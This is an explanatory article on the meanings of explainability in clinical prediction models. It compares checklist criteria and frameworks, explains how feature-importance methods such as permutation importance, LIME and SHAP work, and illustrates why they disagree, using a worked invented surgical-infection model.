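# What it means for a clinical machine learning model to be explainable: feature importance, descriptive accuracy, simulatability and relevance

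## Four things "explainable" can mean in clinical prediction

A clinical prediction model is a calculation that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a disease or will suffer some event within a given time. Such models predict, for example, death in intensive care, stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat and complications after surgery. In machine learning, a computer program sets the numbers in the calculation by fitting them to the records of past patients. Clinicians, patients and regulators often want the resulting model to be explainable, but researchers use that word for several different requirements. A model can come with a ranking of its inputs by importance, a true account of the relationships it has learned, a calculation short enough for a clinician to do mentally, or information that helps a particular person with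 a particular problem. A model that meets one requirement may well fail another.

### From patient record to predicted risk

A model's inputs, such as age, a laboratory value, or whether the patient takes a certain drug, are called its features. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) describes supervised learning, the usual way of building a model from features. A developer starts with a dataset that records each case's features and known outcome, chooses a general form for the calculation, and runs an optimization procedure that tunes the adjustable numbers in it until the outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, or coefficients. The developer then tests the model on cases that were not used in the fitting.

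A small invented model will serve as an example throughout. It predicts infection after surgery from three features and has the form of a logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics:

log odds of infection = −3 + 0.5A + 2.0S + 0.8D

A is the patient's age band (0, 1 or 2), with a third of patients in each. S is 1 for patients who take steroids, and D is 1 for patients with diabetes; both are 0 otherwise. In the invented population, 2% of patients take steroids, 25% have diabetes, and the three features are independent.

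If p is the probability of infection, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−L)), so log odds of 0 give a risk of 50%, and log odds of −3 give a risk of 4.7%. For a patient in the oldest band who takes steroids and has no diabetes (A=2, S=1, D=0), the log odds are −3 + 1 + 2 = 0, so the risk is 50%. Without the steroids, the same patient would have log odds of −2 and a risk of 11.9%.

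Logistic regression adds up its terms on the log odds scale because log odds can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A weight therefore changes the log odds by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in risk varies between patients. Steroids add 2.0 to everyone's log odds. For a patient without diabetes, this raises the risk from 4.7% to 26.9% in the youngest age band, and from 11.9% to 50% in the oldest. Medical papers usually report such weights as odds ratios, which are e raised to the power of the weight. Here the odds ratios are about 7.4 for steroids, 2.2 for diabetes and 1.6 for each step in age band.

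Räz gives several reasons why people can grasp a linear model. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts, the contributions add up, and the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere. All of this holds for the infection model when its output is expressed in log odds. When the output is converted to risk, which is what patients and surgeons care about, the contributions no longer add up, and the effect of steroids depends on the patient's other characteristics.

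Neural networks are harder to follow. A network passes the features through layers of intermediate values, computing each value by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of values from the layer before. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Such a model is a black box because its calculation is too complex for a person to follow. A model is also a black box if its owner keeps the formula secret, even if the formula is short.

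An analyst can explain a black box post hoc, by extracting information from the trained model without changing it. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, sort the methods for doing this into five classes. An analyst can score the importance of each feature, find other patients whom the model treats as similar, test whether the model uses some medical concept, approximate the model with a simpler one, or look for changes to the patient's features that would alter the output. Some of these methods describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and others describe a single prediction.

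### The checklist and its four criteria

Loftus, Tighe and colleagues (2022), in *Ideal algorithms in healthcare*, proposed that an ideal clinical algorithm has six properties: it is explainable, dynamic, precise, autonomous, fair and reproducible. They broke these down into a checklist, which they then tried out on eight highly cited algorithms. Under "explainable" they list four criteria:

- Feature importance: the algorithm conveys the relative importance of features in determining its outputs.
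- Descriptive accuracy: it gives a description of what it has learned, with "weights in a neural network" as the example.
- Simulatability: a clinician can follow the process that generates the predictions and run through it in the head.
- Relevance: it "describes relevancy as judged by the algorithm's target human audience".

An algorithm counts as explainable if it meets every criterion that applies to it, and as partially explainable if it meets only some.

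In the abstract of the same paper, however, Loftus and colleagues use only the first criterion, defining explainable algorithms as those that "convey the relative importance of features in determining outputs". They repeat this definition at the start of their discussion of explainability and in their conclusions. A model that provides just a feature ranking would therefore be explainable under the abstract's definition but only partially explainable under the checklist.

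Clinical researchers often narrow the word in this way. Imrie and colleagues observe that medicine has largely confined itself to feature-based explanations, although machine learning researchers have developed many other kinds. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for developers, treats interpretation largely as running SHAP, software that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, found that only 16 reported an explicit explainability approach. The reviewers added that using SHAP, a feature ranking or an interpretable model did not establish that the explanations were clinically meaningful, stable or useful in decisions.

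### The framework behind the checklist

For everything beyond feature importance, Loftus and colleagues recommend a framework from *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or the model has learned. Their definition includes what other researchers call explainable, intelligible or transparent machine learning. The framework is called PDR, for predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

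Predictive accuracy measures how well a model approximates the relationships in the data, while descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an explanation "objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. Suppose the true weight for diabetes among a hospital's patients were 1.2, but the infection model used 0.8. The model's predictions for diabetic patients would be too low, which is a failure of predictive accuracy. An explanation that reported the weight as 0.8 would still have perfect descriptive accuracy. An explanation that reported it as 1.2 would misdescribe the model, even though 1.2 is the true weight for these patients.

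Murdoch and colleagues add that predictive accuracy must be measured on test data that resemble the population of interest, since results from one hospital may not carry over to others. A good average can also hide a much higher error in one class of patients. Loftus and colleagues conclude that clinicians should trust the output less for a patient in such a class.

Many papers call descriptive accuracy fidelity or faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness a little more narrowly, as how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. Its example is a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may come to rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

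This property differs from plausibility, which *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes as agreement between an explanation and domain knowledge. The report of 1.2 for diabetes in the example above is plausible but unfaithful. A clinician who knows the medical literature but cannot see the formula would probably prefer it to the faithful report.

Murdoch and colleagues call an interpretation relevant if "it provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". A doctor diagnosing one patient wants different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. *Evaluating Explainability* applies a similar idea to mammograms. If the task is to assess breast density, a relevant explanation must focus on the dense tissue, and one that highlights peripheral areas may look plausible without helping with the task.

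This framework has three standards for judging an explanation and a range of methods that may or may not meet them. Simulatability and feature importance belong with the methods. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish model-based methods, in which the developer builds a model that people can readily understand, from post hoc methods. Simulatability is one of several model-based routes to descriptive accuracy. Others are sparsity, which means having few nonzero weights, and modularity, which means that people can interpret parts of the model independently. Feature importance scores are one possible output of post hoc analysis.

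Loftus and colleagues treat two of the standards (descriptive accuracy and relevance), one route (simulatability) and one output (feature importance) as four criteria of equal rank, and leave out predictive accuracy. A simple model that clinicians can work through in their heads will usually earn the point for descriptive accuracy as well as simulatability, because its formula is also its description. A feature ranking earns a point just for being provided. Under the original framework, someone would still have to check whether the ranking describes the model accurately and is useful to its readers.

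### How the definitions shifted

Descriptive accuracy changed the most between the framework and the checklist. In the body of their paper, Loftus and colleagues first stay close to Murdoch's definition, writing of the ability of explainability mechanisms "to describe objectively what the model has learned". In the next paragraph they use the term for "objective indicators of what the model learned", and give regression coefficients and neural network weights as examples. The checklist criterion requires only a description, whether or not it is accurate, so a matter of degree has become a yes-or-no item.

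For the infection model the change makes no difference. Its developer can publish the numbers −3, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8, which describe it accurately. The weights and layer layout of a neural network also specify it completely, and anyone with the file can print them, but Imrie and colleagues point out that writing out a network's computation does not make it interpretable. Murdoch and colleagues likewise warn that networks store the relationships between variables "in nonobvious forms".

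In many networks, the size of a single weight has no fixed meaning, unlike the 2.0 for steroids in the infection model. These networks use units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative sum with zero. Doubling every weight and constant in a unit's sum and halving every weight that leads out of the unit leaves the prediction for every patient unchanged. A printout of a million weights would satisfy the checklist's example, but a surgeon could not learn from it whether steroids raise the risk of infection.

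Loftus and colleagues also write that descriptive accuracy "is difficult to achieve" with deep neural networks, which would hardly be true if a list of weights were enough. They probably meant something closer to Murdoch's definition and chose a bad example, but a rater using only the checklist couldn't know that.

The meaning of relevance has shifted too, although less in Loftus than elsewhere. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses*, a paper on how treatment effects differ between groups of patients, restates the PDR framework and defines relevancy as whether the audience can reasonably understand the findings. This is a weaker requirement than insight into a problem, because a patient can understand that her age raises her risk of infection without learning anything that could affect her decision.

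Loftus and colleagues also tie relevance to a purpose and recommend that the intended audience grade it. For an algorithm that predicts complications after surgery, they suggest that researchers could use explanations to choose better features, while patients planning an elective operation could learn which important risk factors they can modify, such as poor blood glucose control or smoking. This helps patients only if changing the factor changes the risk, and Loftus and colleagues note that the PDR framework intentionally leaves causal inference aside. Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretable machine learning cannot verify whether a relationship is causal, so evidence that quitting smoking before surgery helps would have to come from outside the model.

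### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Three years before the PDR framework appeared, Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. He found that papers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton separates post hoc explanation from transparency, which he defines as some understanding of a model's mechanism, and divides transparency into three kinds.

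A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. Lipton acknowledges that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. For example, a decision tree may have an enormous number of branches, while the prediction for any one patient follows only a short path through it.

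A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but no comparable guarantee exists for modern deep learning.

The infection model does well on all three, but Lipton's warning about decomposability applies to most real models of its type. A feature's weight can depend heavily on which other features the developer included. For example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also contains indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. This is largely not a problem for the infection model because its invented features are independent of one another, but real clinical features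 tend to be correlated.

The checklist has no separate item for decomposability and seems to include some of it under simulatability. Loftus and colleagues write that the odds ratios of a simple logistic regression allow clinicians to simulate the model mentally. An odds ratio of 7.4 for steroids explains one part of the infection model, but a clinician who had all three odds ratios could not calculate the 50% risk without the constant of −3.

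Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models lose simulatability when they have very many features, and decomposability when those features are heavily engineered. He also cautions that post hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers optimize them to satisfy subjective demands. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further and urges developers to use interpretable models from the start. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Murdoch and colleagues hold that practitioners sometimes face one, which is compatible with Rudin's claim as she words it, but the emphasis differs.

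Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition, and that advice still applies. Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, find no clear consensus on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Some researchers they review reserve "explainability" for the internal logic of a model, while others use "interpretability" for nearly the same thing. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* likewise reports that neither word has a formal definition. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, and they define explainability relative to a given audience.

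### What each sense requires of the infection model

Feature importance requires scores for age band, steroid use and diabetes, across all patients or for one patient, to show which counts more. Descriptive accuracy, in Murdoch's sense, requires that any account of the model agree with the formula, for instance that steroids add 2.0 to the log odds regardless of the patient's age or diabetes. Simulatability requires that a clinician who knows the formula can calculate the log odds for a patient with A=2, S=1 and D=0 and convert them to a probability of 50%. Relevance requires that the explanation give a particular person, such as a surgeon deciding whether to postpone this patient's operation, insight into the problem at hand.

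## Feature importance: how the scores are computed and what they claim

A feature importance score can refer to a whole dataset or to one patient. For a dataset, it measures how much the model's outputs, or its predictive performance, depend on the feature across all patients. For one patient, it is an attribution, the feature's share of the difference between that patient's prediction and some baseline. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) suggests that attributions are the most common way to explain an individual prediction. The two kinds of score can differ sharply for the same feature. In the infection example, steroid use explains most of the older patient's high risk, but 98% of patients in that population do not take steroids.

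Scores also differ in what they measure. *Explaining patient-level prediction models using permutation feature importance and SHAP* (Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that measure a feature's effect on the output from those that measure its effect on performance. A research summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025) sorts methods by their starting point. Some remove a feature from the full model and measure the loss, some add it to an empty model and measure the gain, and others average its contribution over many combinations of features.

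### Permutation importance

To compute permutation importance, an analyst measures the model's performance on patients with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among those patients, and measures the same model's performance again. If the feature is diabetes, each patient gets somebody else's diabetes entry but keeps their own age and steroid use. The drop in performance is the feature's importance. The analyst usually repeats the shuffle several times to average out chance, then moves on to the next feature.

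The ranking depends on the performance measure. Suppose infections in the invented population occur exactly at the rates the model predicts, and the analyst uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. Shuffling steroid use would worsen the score by 0.0045, compared with 0.0031 for age band and 0.0029 for diabetes. Shuffling changes the steroid entry for only about 4% of patients, but their predicted risk moves by 33 percentage points on average, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. Shuffling diabetes changes the entry for 37.5% of patients, whose predicted risk moves by 8 points on average.

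Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a much less sensitive measure. With a cut-off of 50%, shuffling a value affects accuracy only if it moves a patient's prediction across the cut-off, and the infection model puts only about one patient in 300 above it.

Permutation importance does not require retraining, but Markus and colleagues point out that the scores need not add up to the model's performance and that shuffling can produce unrealistic patients, especially when features are correlated. If an analyst shuffles pregnancy status, for example, some men will be recorded as pregnant. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

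Leave-one-covariate-out, which MCML describes alongside permutation importance, avoids this problem by retraining the model without the feature. However, it measures how much performance a new model loses without the feature, rather than how much the existing model relies on it. If two laboratory tests carry the same information, dropping either one and retraining will barely affect performance, so both will score close to zero even if the original model uses both heavily.

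### Split-based importance in tree models

Models built from decision trees have a score that takes less computation, because the program calculates it during training. A tree divides patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient takes steroids. At each step the program picks the question that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are within each group. A common choice is the Gini impurity, 2p(1−p), where p is the share of the group that has the outcome. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and highest when p is 0.5.

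A feature's importance is the total reduction in impurity from all the questions that use it, with each reduction weighted by the share of patients who reach that question. Random forests and boosted trees combine many trees, so the software adds up or averages the totals. In a tree grown on a very large sample of the invented patients, the first question would be about steroids because it would reduce the Gini impurity by 0.0042, compared with 0.0026 for a question about diabetes and 0.0023 for the best question about age band. Later questions would add to the totals for age and diabetes.

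This score measures how useful a feature was in building the trees. A laboratory measurement can take many values and so offers many possible cut-offs, some of which will separate the training patients well by chance. Such a feature can score highly without improving predictions for new patients. The score also has no sign, so it does not show whether a high potassium level raises or lowers the predicted risk.

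### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a clinical model's prediction for one patient by approximating the model for similar patients. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record and obtains the clinical model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original record. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores, and each one estimates how the clinical model's output would change if that feature changed for a similar patient.

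Fitting the log odds of the infection model, with the features coded as before, would give coefficients of 0.5, 2.0 and 0.8 for every patient, because the model is linear on that scale. On the risk scale, steroids raise risk more for older patients than for younger ones, so the fitted coefficient for steroids depends on which patient the analyst picks and on how far the altered copies spread around that patient. The analyst has to choose this spread, and the clinical problem usually doesn't determine the right value.

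### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a prediction model, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose someone reveals the patient's features one at a time. The prediction starts at the average, moves up or down with each new feature, and ends at the model's output for the patient. The change from a feature may depend on which features came before it, so its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) explains SHAP similarly, as steps from the mean prediction.

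In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group T of features without i, including the empty group. |T| is the number of features in T, and v(T) is the expected output for someone who knows only the patient's values for those features. The second bracket is the step, or change in expected output, when feature i is added to the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. With three features, a step taken first or last has weight 1/3, and a step taken after one particular other feature has weight 1/6.

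In the infection example, the average age band is 1, the average of the steroid feature is 0.02 and the average of the diabetes feature is 0.25. The average log odds, which serve as the baseline, are therefore −3 + 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.2 = −2.26, corresponding to a risk of about 9%. Revealing first that the patient takes steroids raises the log odds from −2.26 to −0.30. Revealing it last, after age and diabetes, raises them from −1.96 to 0. Both steps are 1.96, and the order makes no difference. For any linear model with independent features, the attribution reduces to

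weight × (patient's value − average value)

For the patient in the oldest band who takes steroids and has no diabetes, this gives:

- Age: 0.5 × (2 − 1) = +0.5
- Steroids: 2.0 × (1 − 0.02) = +1.96
- Diabetes: 0.8 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.2

Adding these to the baseline of −2.26 gives log odds of 0, which is the patient's risk of 50%.

Diabetes raises the predicted risk in this model, and its score is negative here because the patient does not have it. A quarter of the population has diabetes, so the baseline includes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for it, and that 0.2 is subtracted for a patient without the disease. A patient with diabetes would get 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. A clinician who sees "diabetes: −0.2" on a chart could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the model treats diabetes as protective.

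The order does matter when the analyst explains the risk itself. The average risk in the population is 10.8%, slightly more than the risk at the average log odds. Revealing steroid use first raises the predicted risk by 32 percentage points, from 10.8% to 43.0%. Revealing it last raises the risk by 37 points, from 12.7% to 50%. The average contribution over all six orders is 34.6 points for steroid use, 8.1 for age and −3.5 for diabetes. These again add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk.

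Markus and colleagues list this additivity, under the name efficiency, among four properties behind the claim that Shapley values divide a prediction fairly. The others are symmetry (features that contribute equally get equal scores), the dummy property (a feature that never contributes gets zero) and linearity (if a model is the sum of two models, its attributions are the sums of theirs). These mathematical properties do not establish whether a clinician can use the result.

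Analysts usually score a feature for the whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of its attributions over all patients. In the infection model, the mean absolute attributions are 0.33 for age, 0.30 for diabetes and 0.08 for steroids. Steroids come last because the 98% of patients who do not take them each have a steroid attribution of only −0.04. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* gives a clinical example from a study of *E. coli* infection among 52,554 intensive care patients, in which SHAP identified gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium levels as key predictors. Such a list can omit a feature that is decisive for a small group of patients.

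Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, because a model with 50 features has 2^50 groups of features, or about a million billion. Markus and colleagues therefore used KernelSHAP, a version of the software that estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups, and applied it to 1,000 patients. Faster methods exist for particular types of model, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

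### The choice of baseline

An attribution explains a difference, so it depends on what the analyst compares the patient with. If the comparison group were a transplant ward where everyone takes steroids, and the other averages stayed the same, the baseline would be −0.3, or a risk of 43%. The same patient would then get +0.5 for age, 0 for steroids and −0.2 for diabetes. If the analyst instead compared the patient with someone in the youngest age band who has no diabetes and takes no steroids, the attributions would be +1 for age, +2 for steroids and 0 for diabetes.

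All three accounts are correct for the infection model. They explain why the patient's risk is higher than that of an average surgical patient, an average transplant patient and a young patient without risk factors, respectively. A surgeon might want any of these comparisons, but a chart of SHAP values is hard to interpret if it doesn't show the comparison group. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports that the reference value for a simulated kidney disease model came from a random sample of 5,000 patients in the development data.

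Correlated features require a further choice. To calculate v(T), the software has to fill in the features not yet revealed, drawing their values either from the whole population or only from patients who match on the features already revealed. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observed "some confusion on which probability distribution is the right one for dropped features".

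The choice can change the result substantially. Suppose that every patient on steroids also takes a stomach-protecting drug, that nobody else takes it, and that the infection model gives this drug a weight of zero. If the software draws missing values from the whole population, the drug gets an attribution of 0 and steroids keep their 1.96. If it draws them from matching patients, knowing that a patient takes the drug implies that the patient also takes steroids, so the two features get 0.98 each. This explains how Markus and colleagues can list the dummy property as an advantage of SHAP and also warn that SHAP can give importance to features the model does not use.

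Drawing from the whole population keeps the explanation closer to the formula, but it creates patients who take steroids without the stomach drug, a combination no real patient has. Drawing from matching patients avoids such combinations but gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. Under either option, the attribution for steroids is not an estimate of what would happen if the patient stopped taking them.

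### DeepSOFA and its attention heatmaps

DeepSOFA (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) is a neural network that predicts death in hospital among intensive care patients. It is built from the variables of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a widely used score that adds up points for six organ systems, typically using the worst measurements from the past 24 hours. DeepSOFA's 14 inputs are mean arterial pressure, two measures of oxygen in the blood, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, mechanical ventilation, the Glasgow Coma Scale, urine output, platelet count, bilirubin, creatinine and the doses of four drugs that support the circulation. It takes these as hourly series and updates its prediction every hour.

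Shickel and colleagues trained the network on 48,948 intensive care admissions in Boston and tested it on 36,216 in Florida. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over the whole stay, DeepSOFA had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 and 0.85 for two ways of predicting death from the SOFA score. But its predicted risks of death were too high for survivors, averaging 20–40%.

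A 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis had increasing trouble breathing and needed a breathing tube. During this time, the published death rates for her SOFA score still implied a risk of about 5%, while DeepSOFA's estimate rose to 50–80%. She later died after a cardiac arrest. An intensive care doctor who saw both estimates would want to know which measurements had raised DeepSOFA's. Shickel and colleagues note that the factors behind a high risk are possible targets for treatment if doctors can modify them.

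The researchers used an attention mechanism. At each hour, the network assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current hour and every earlier hour, and uses them to combine its internal representations of those hours. A heatmap displays the weights. For one survivor, the network gave a high weight to the fifth hour after admission and continued to do so for the remaining seven hours of the stay. The researchers then checked the patient's measurements and found that creatinine had fallen while urine output and the coma score had risen. They concluded that these changes appeared to have contributed to the prediction of survival.

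Loftus and colleagues later described the DeepSOFA heatmaps as showing "each variable's relative contributions at each time step". But the heatmaps in the original paper show weights for hours, not variables, and the researchers linked the fifth hour to creatinine by reading the chart themselves. The attention weights would look the same whether the network had relied on creatinine, urine output or something else that happened at that time.

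The weights are hard to interpret even as scores for hours. DeepSOFA is a recurrent network, so its internal representation of the fifth hour also carries information from the four hours before it, and a high weight on that hour may reflect an earlier event. A weight's effect also depends on the representation it multiplies, so a large weight contributes little if that representation barely affects the output.

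A later study by Neely and colleagues compared attention-based explanations with LIME, two versions of SHAP and other importance methods, and found that their rankings often disagreed (cited in Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). Disagreement alone doesn't show that attention is wrong, since the other methods may be wrong too, but it does mean that clinicians should not take an attention heatmap as a substitute for an attribution.

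Shickel and colleagues obtained some evidence about the variables in another way, by training six further networks, each on the variables of a single organ system. The networks for the nervous system, breathing and circulation predicted death best. These systems were also measured most often. Bilirubin, by contrast, was missing altogether from about half of the admissions, and the researchers filled the gaps with normal values. The comparison shows which measurements carry information about death, given how they were recorded, but not how the 14-variable network combines them.

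### How far the methods disagree

For the infection model, permutation importance with the Brier score ranks steroids first, while mean absolute attribution ranks them last. Both calculations are correct. They differ because steroids cause large changes in risk for a few patients, which greatly affect squared error but have little effect on attributions averaged over all patients.

Markus and colleagues found a similar pattern in real records. They used data on 289,082 patients aged 60 or older who had visited a Dutch general practitioner, and built a regression model with 50 features to predict death within 90 days. They ranked the features by coefficient, by permutation importance and by SHAP. Together, the three top-five lists contained nine different features. Two, a recent corneal ulcer and a recent vascular disorder of the pelvis, were on all three lists. But use of goserelin, a cancer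 drug, ranked 45th by coefficient, 27th by permutation importance and 4th by SHAP.

Some of that disagreement may come from using accuracy as the performance measure for permutation importance. Only 1.9% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 98.1% accurate, and shuffling a feature could change accuracy very little. Markus and colleagues were not surprised by the disagreement, because permutation importance explains performance while SHAP and coefficients explain predictions. They add that users may not realize that this difference can change the ranking.

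Other studies of health records also find that feature importance methods can disagree. *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records* (La Cava, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) compared statistical tests of single features, information-theoretic measures, permutation importance and logistic regression coefficients. The methods correlated poorly even when the models performed about equally well. Permutation importance applied to random forests and boosted trees showed the most agreement and most often matched the clinical interpretation. That match is evidence of plausibility rather than descriptive accuracy. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) likewise reports that explanations can agree poorly on the main features or conflict with expert knowledge.

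Krishna and colleagues developed measures of how much explanations of the same prediction disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. Almost all the interviewees thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so the measures use only the top features, their order and their signs. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement counts only those that have the same sign.

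For the patient in the infection example, LIME's coefficients on the log odds scale rank the features as steroids (2.0), diabetes (0.8) and age (0.5). The order by absolute Shapley value is steroids (1.96), age (0.5) and diabetes (−0.2). Feature agreement for the top two features is 1/2. Over all three features, rank agreement is 1/3, because only steroids keep their position, and sign agreement is 2/3, because diabetes changes sign. The sign changes because LIME's coefficient describes the effect of having diabetes, while the Shapley value describes the effect of this patient not having it.

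Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes with each input. The datasets covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs, but no patients. For a neural network trained on the seven features of the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

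Random sampling inside LIME and KernelSHAP probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers either ran the methods until the scores stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder for any method to explain, so that different methods produce "differently false explanations". That could account for some of the disagreement about neural networks, which was at least as strong as the disagreement about logistic regression. But the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, which is easy to describe accurately, so differences in what the scores measure must also contribute.

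People often have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to users of these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. In *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data*, Markus, Fridgeirsson and colleagues argue that conflicting explanations make a model less transparent to its users. They propose modifying real health data step by step to measure which kinds of complexity increase the disagreement.

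### Stability under retraining

A ranking can also change when the developer keeps the same method but retrains the model on different patients. In the infection example, the mean absolute attributions are 0.33 for age and 0.30 for diabetes. If a developer refitted the model on new samples of 1,000 patients from the same population, a standard approximation suggests that diabetes would rank above age in roughly two refits out of five. The weight for steroids would vary even more, because only about 20 patients in each sample would take them.

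Real models have more features, many of them correlated, and these can carry overlapping information. In the simulated kidney disease data of Carriero and colleagues, smoking raised the risk by causing high blood pressure, but it had the lowest importance of the four features because blood pressure already supplied most of the same information. When two features are more evenly matched, small changes in the training data can determine which one scores higher. In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues summarize several studies of health records and report that models were unstable in both the variables they included and the signs of their coefficients. A feature could thus appear to raise risk in one version of a model and lower it in another.

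In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) argue that models that predict poorly can still be used to study feature importance, contrary to the common belief that a model must first be accurate. They degraded models by removing either patients or features from three synthetic and six real biomedical datasets, then compared the resulting feature ranks with those from the full data.

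*Ten key considerations* recommends checking stability by repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples (random samples drawn with replacement from the original patients) or with several random seeds. A model fails the check if its most influential features change rank substantially or if their effects change direction. To test the model as well as the explanation, developers have to retrain the model on each sample, because recalculating SHAP values for a fixed model shows only how the scores vary with the choice of patients. A ranking that passes the check can still depend on the baseline and the importance method, since neither changes between repetitions.

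## Why a ranking of features does not describe what the model learned

Even a perfectly stable ranking leaves out most of what a model has learned. Anyone with the infection model's formula can calculate any patient's risk, but the ranking "age, diabetes, steroids" does not show whether steroids raise or lower the risk, by how much, or whether their effect depends on the patient's age.

### Weights and importance

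The infection model's weights rank steroids first, with an odds ratio of 7.4, followed by diabetes (2.2) and age band (1.6). The mean absolute attributions give the reverse order. Both orders are correct. A weight does not depend on how many patients have the feature, whereas a mean absolute attribution is low for a drug that few patients take. A surgeon whose patient takes steroids needs the weight, but a hospital that wants to know why predicted risks differ among its patients would learn more from the attributions.

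The order of the weights also depends on the units of each feature. One unit of the age feature is a whole band. If the developer coded the same three bands as 0, 20 and 40 years, the weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.025 and the odds ratio to 1.03, but the predictions would not change. Age would then look negligible beside diabetes, although moving from the youngest band to the oldest adds 1.0 to the log odds and diabetes adds only 0.8.

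Developers often deal with differences in units by standardizing, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting the model. This multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, giving 0.41 for age, 0.35 for diabetes and 0.28 for steroids. The order now matches that of the attributions, and in both cases steroids come last because steroid use varies little in this population. On a ward where half the patients take steroids, the standardized weight for steroids would be 1.0, the highest of the three, even though the formula hasn't changed. Standardized weights are also awkward to explain to a clinician, because one standard deviation of steroid use is 0.14 and a patient either takes steroids or doesn't.

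### When exact weights mislead

Suppose the hospital records each patient's age band twice, once on the admission form and once on the anaesthetist's chart, and the two entries always agree. A model that uses both could have weights of 0.5 and 0 for the two copies, 0.25 and 0.25, or 1.5 and −1.0. Each pair adds up to 0.5, so all three models make the same prediction for every patient.

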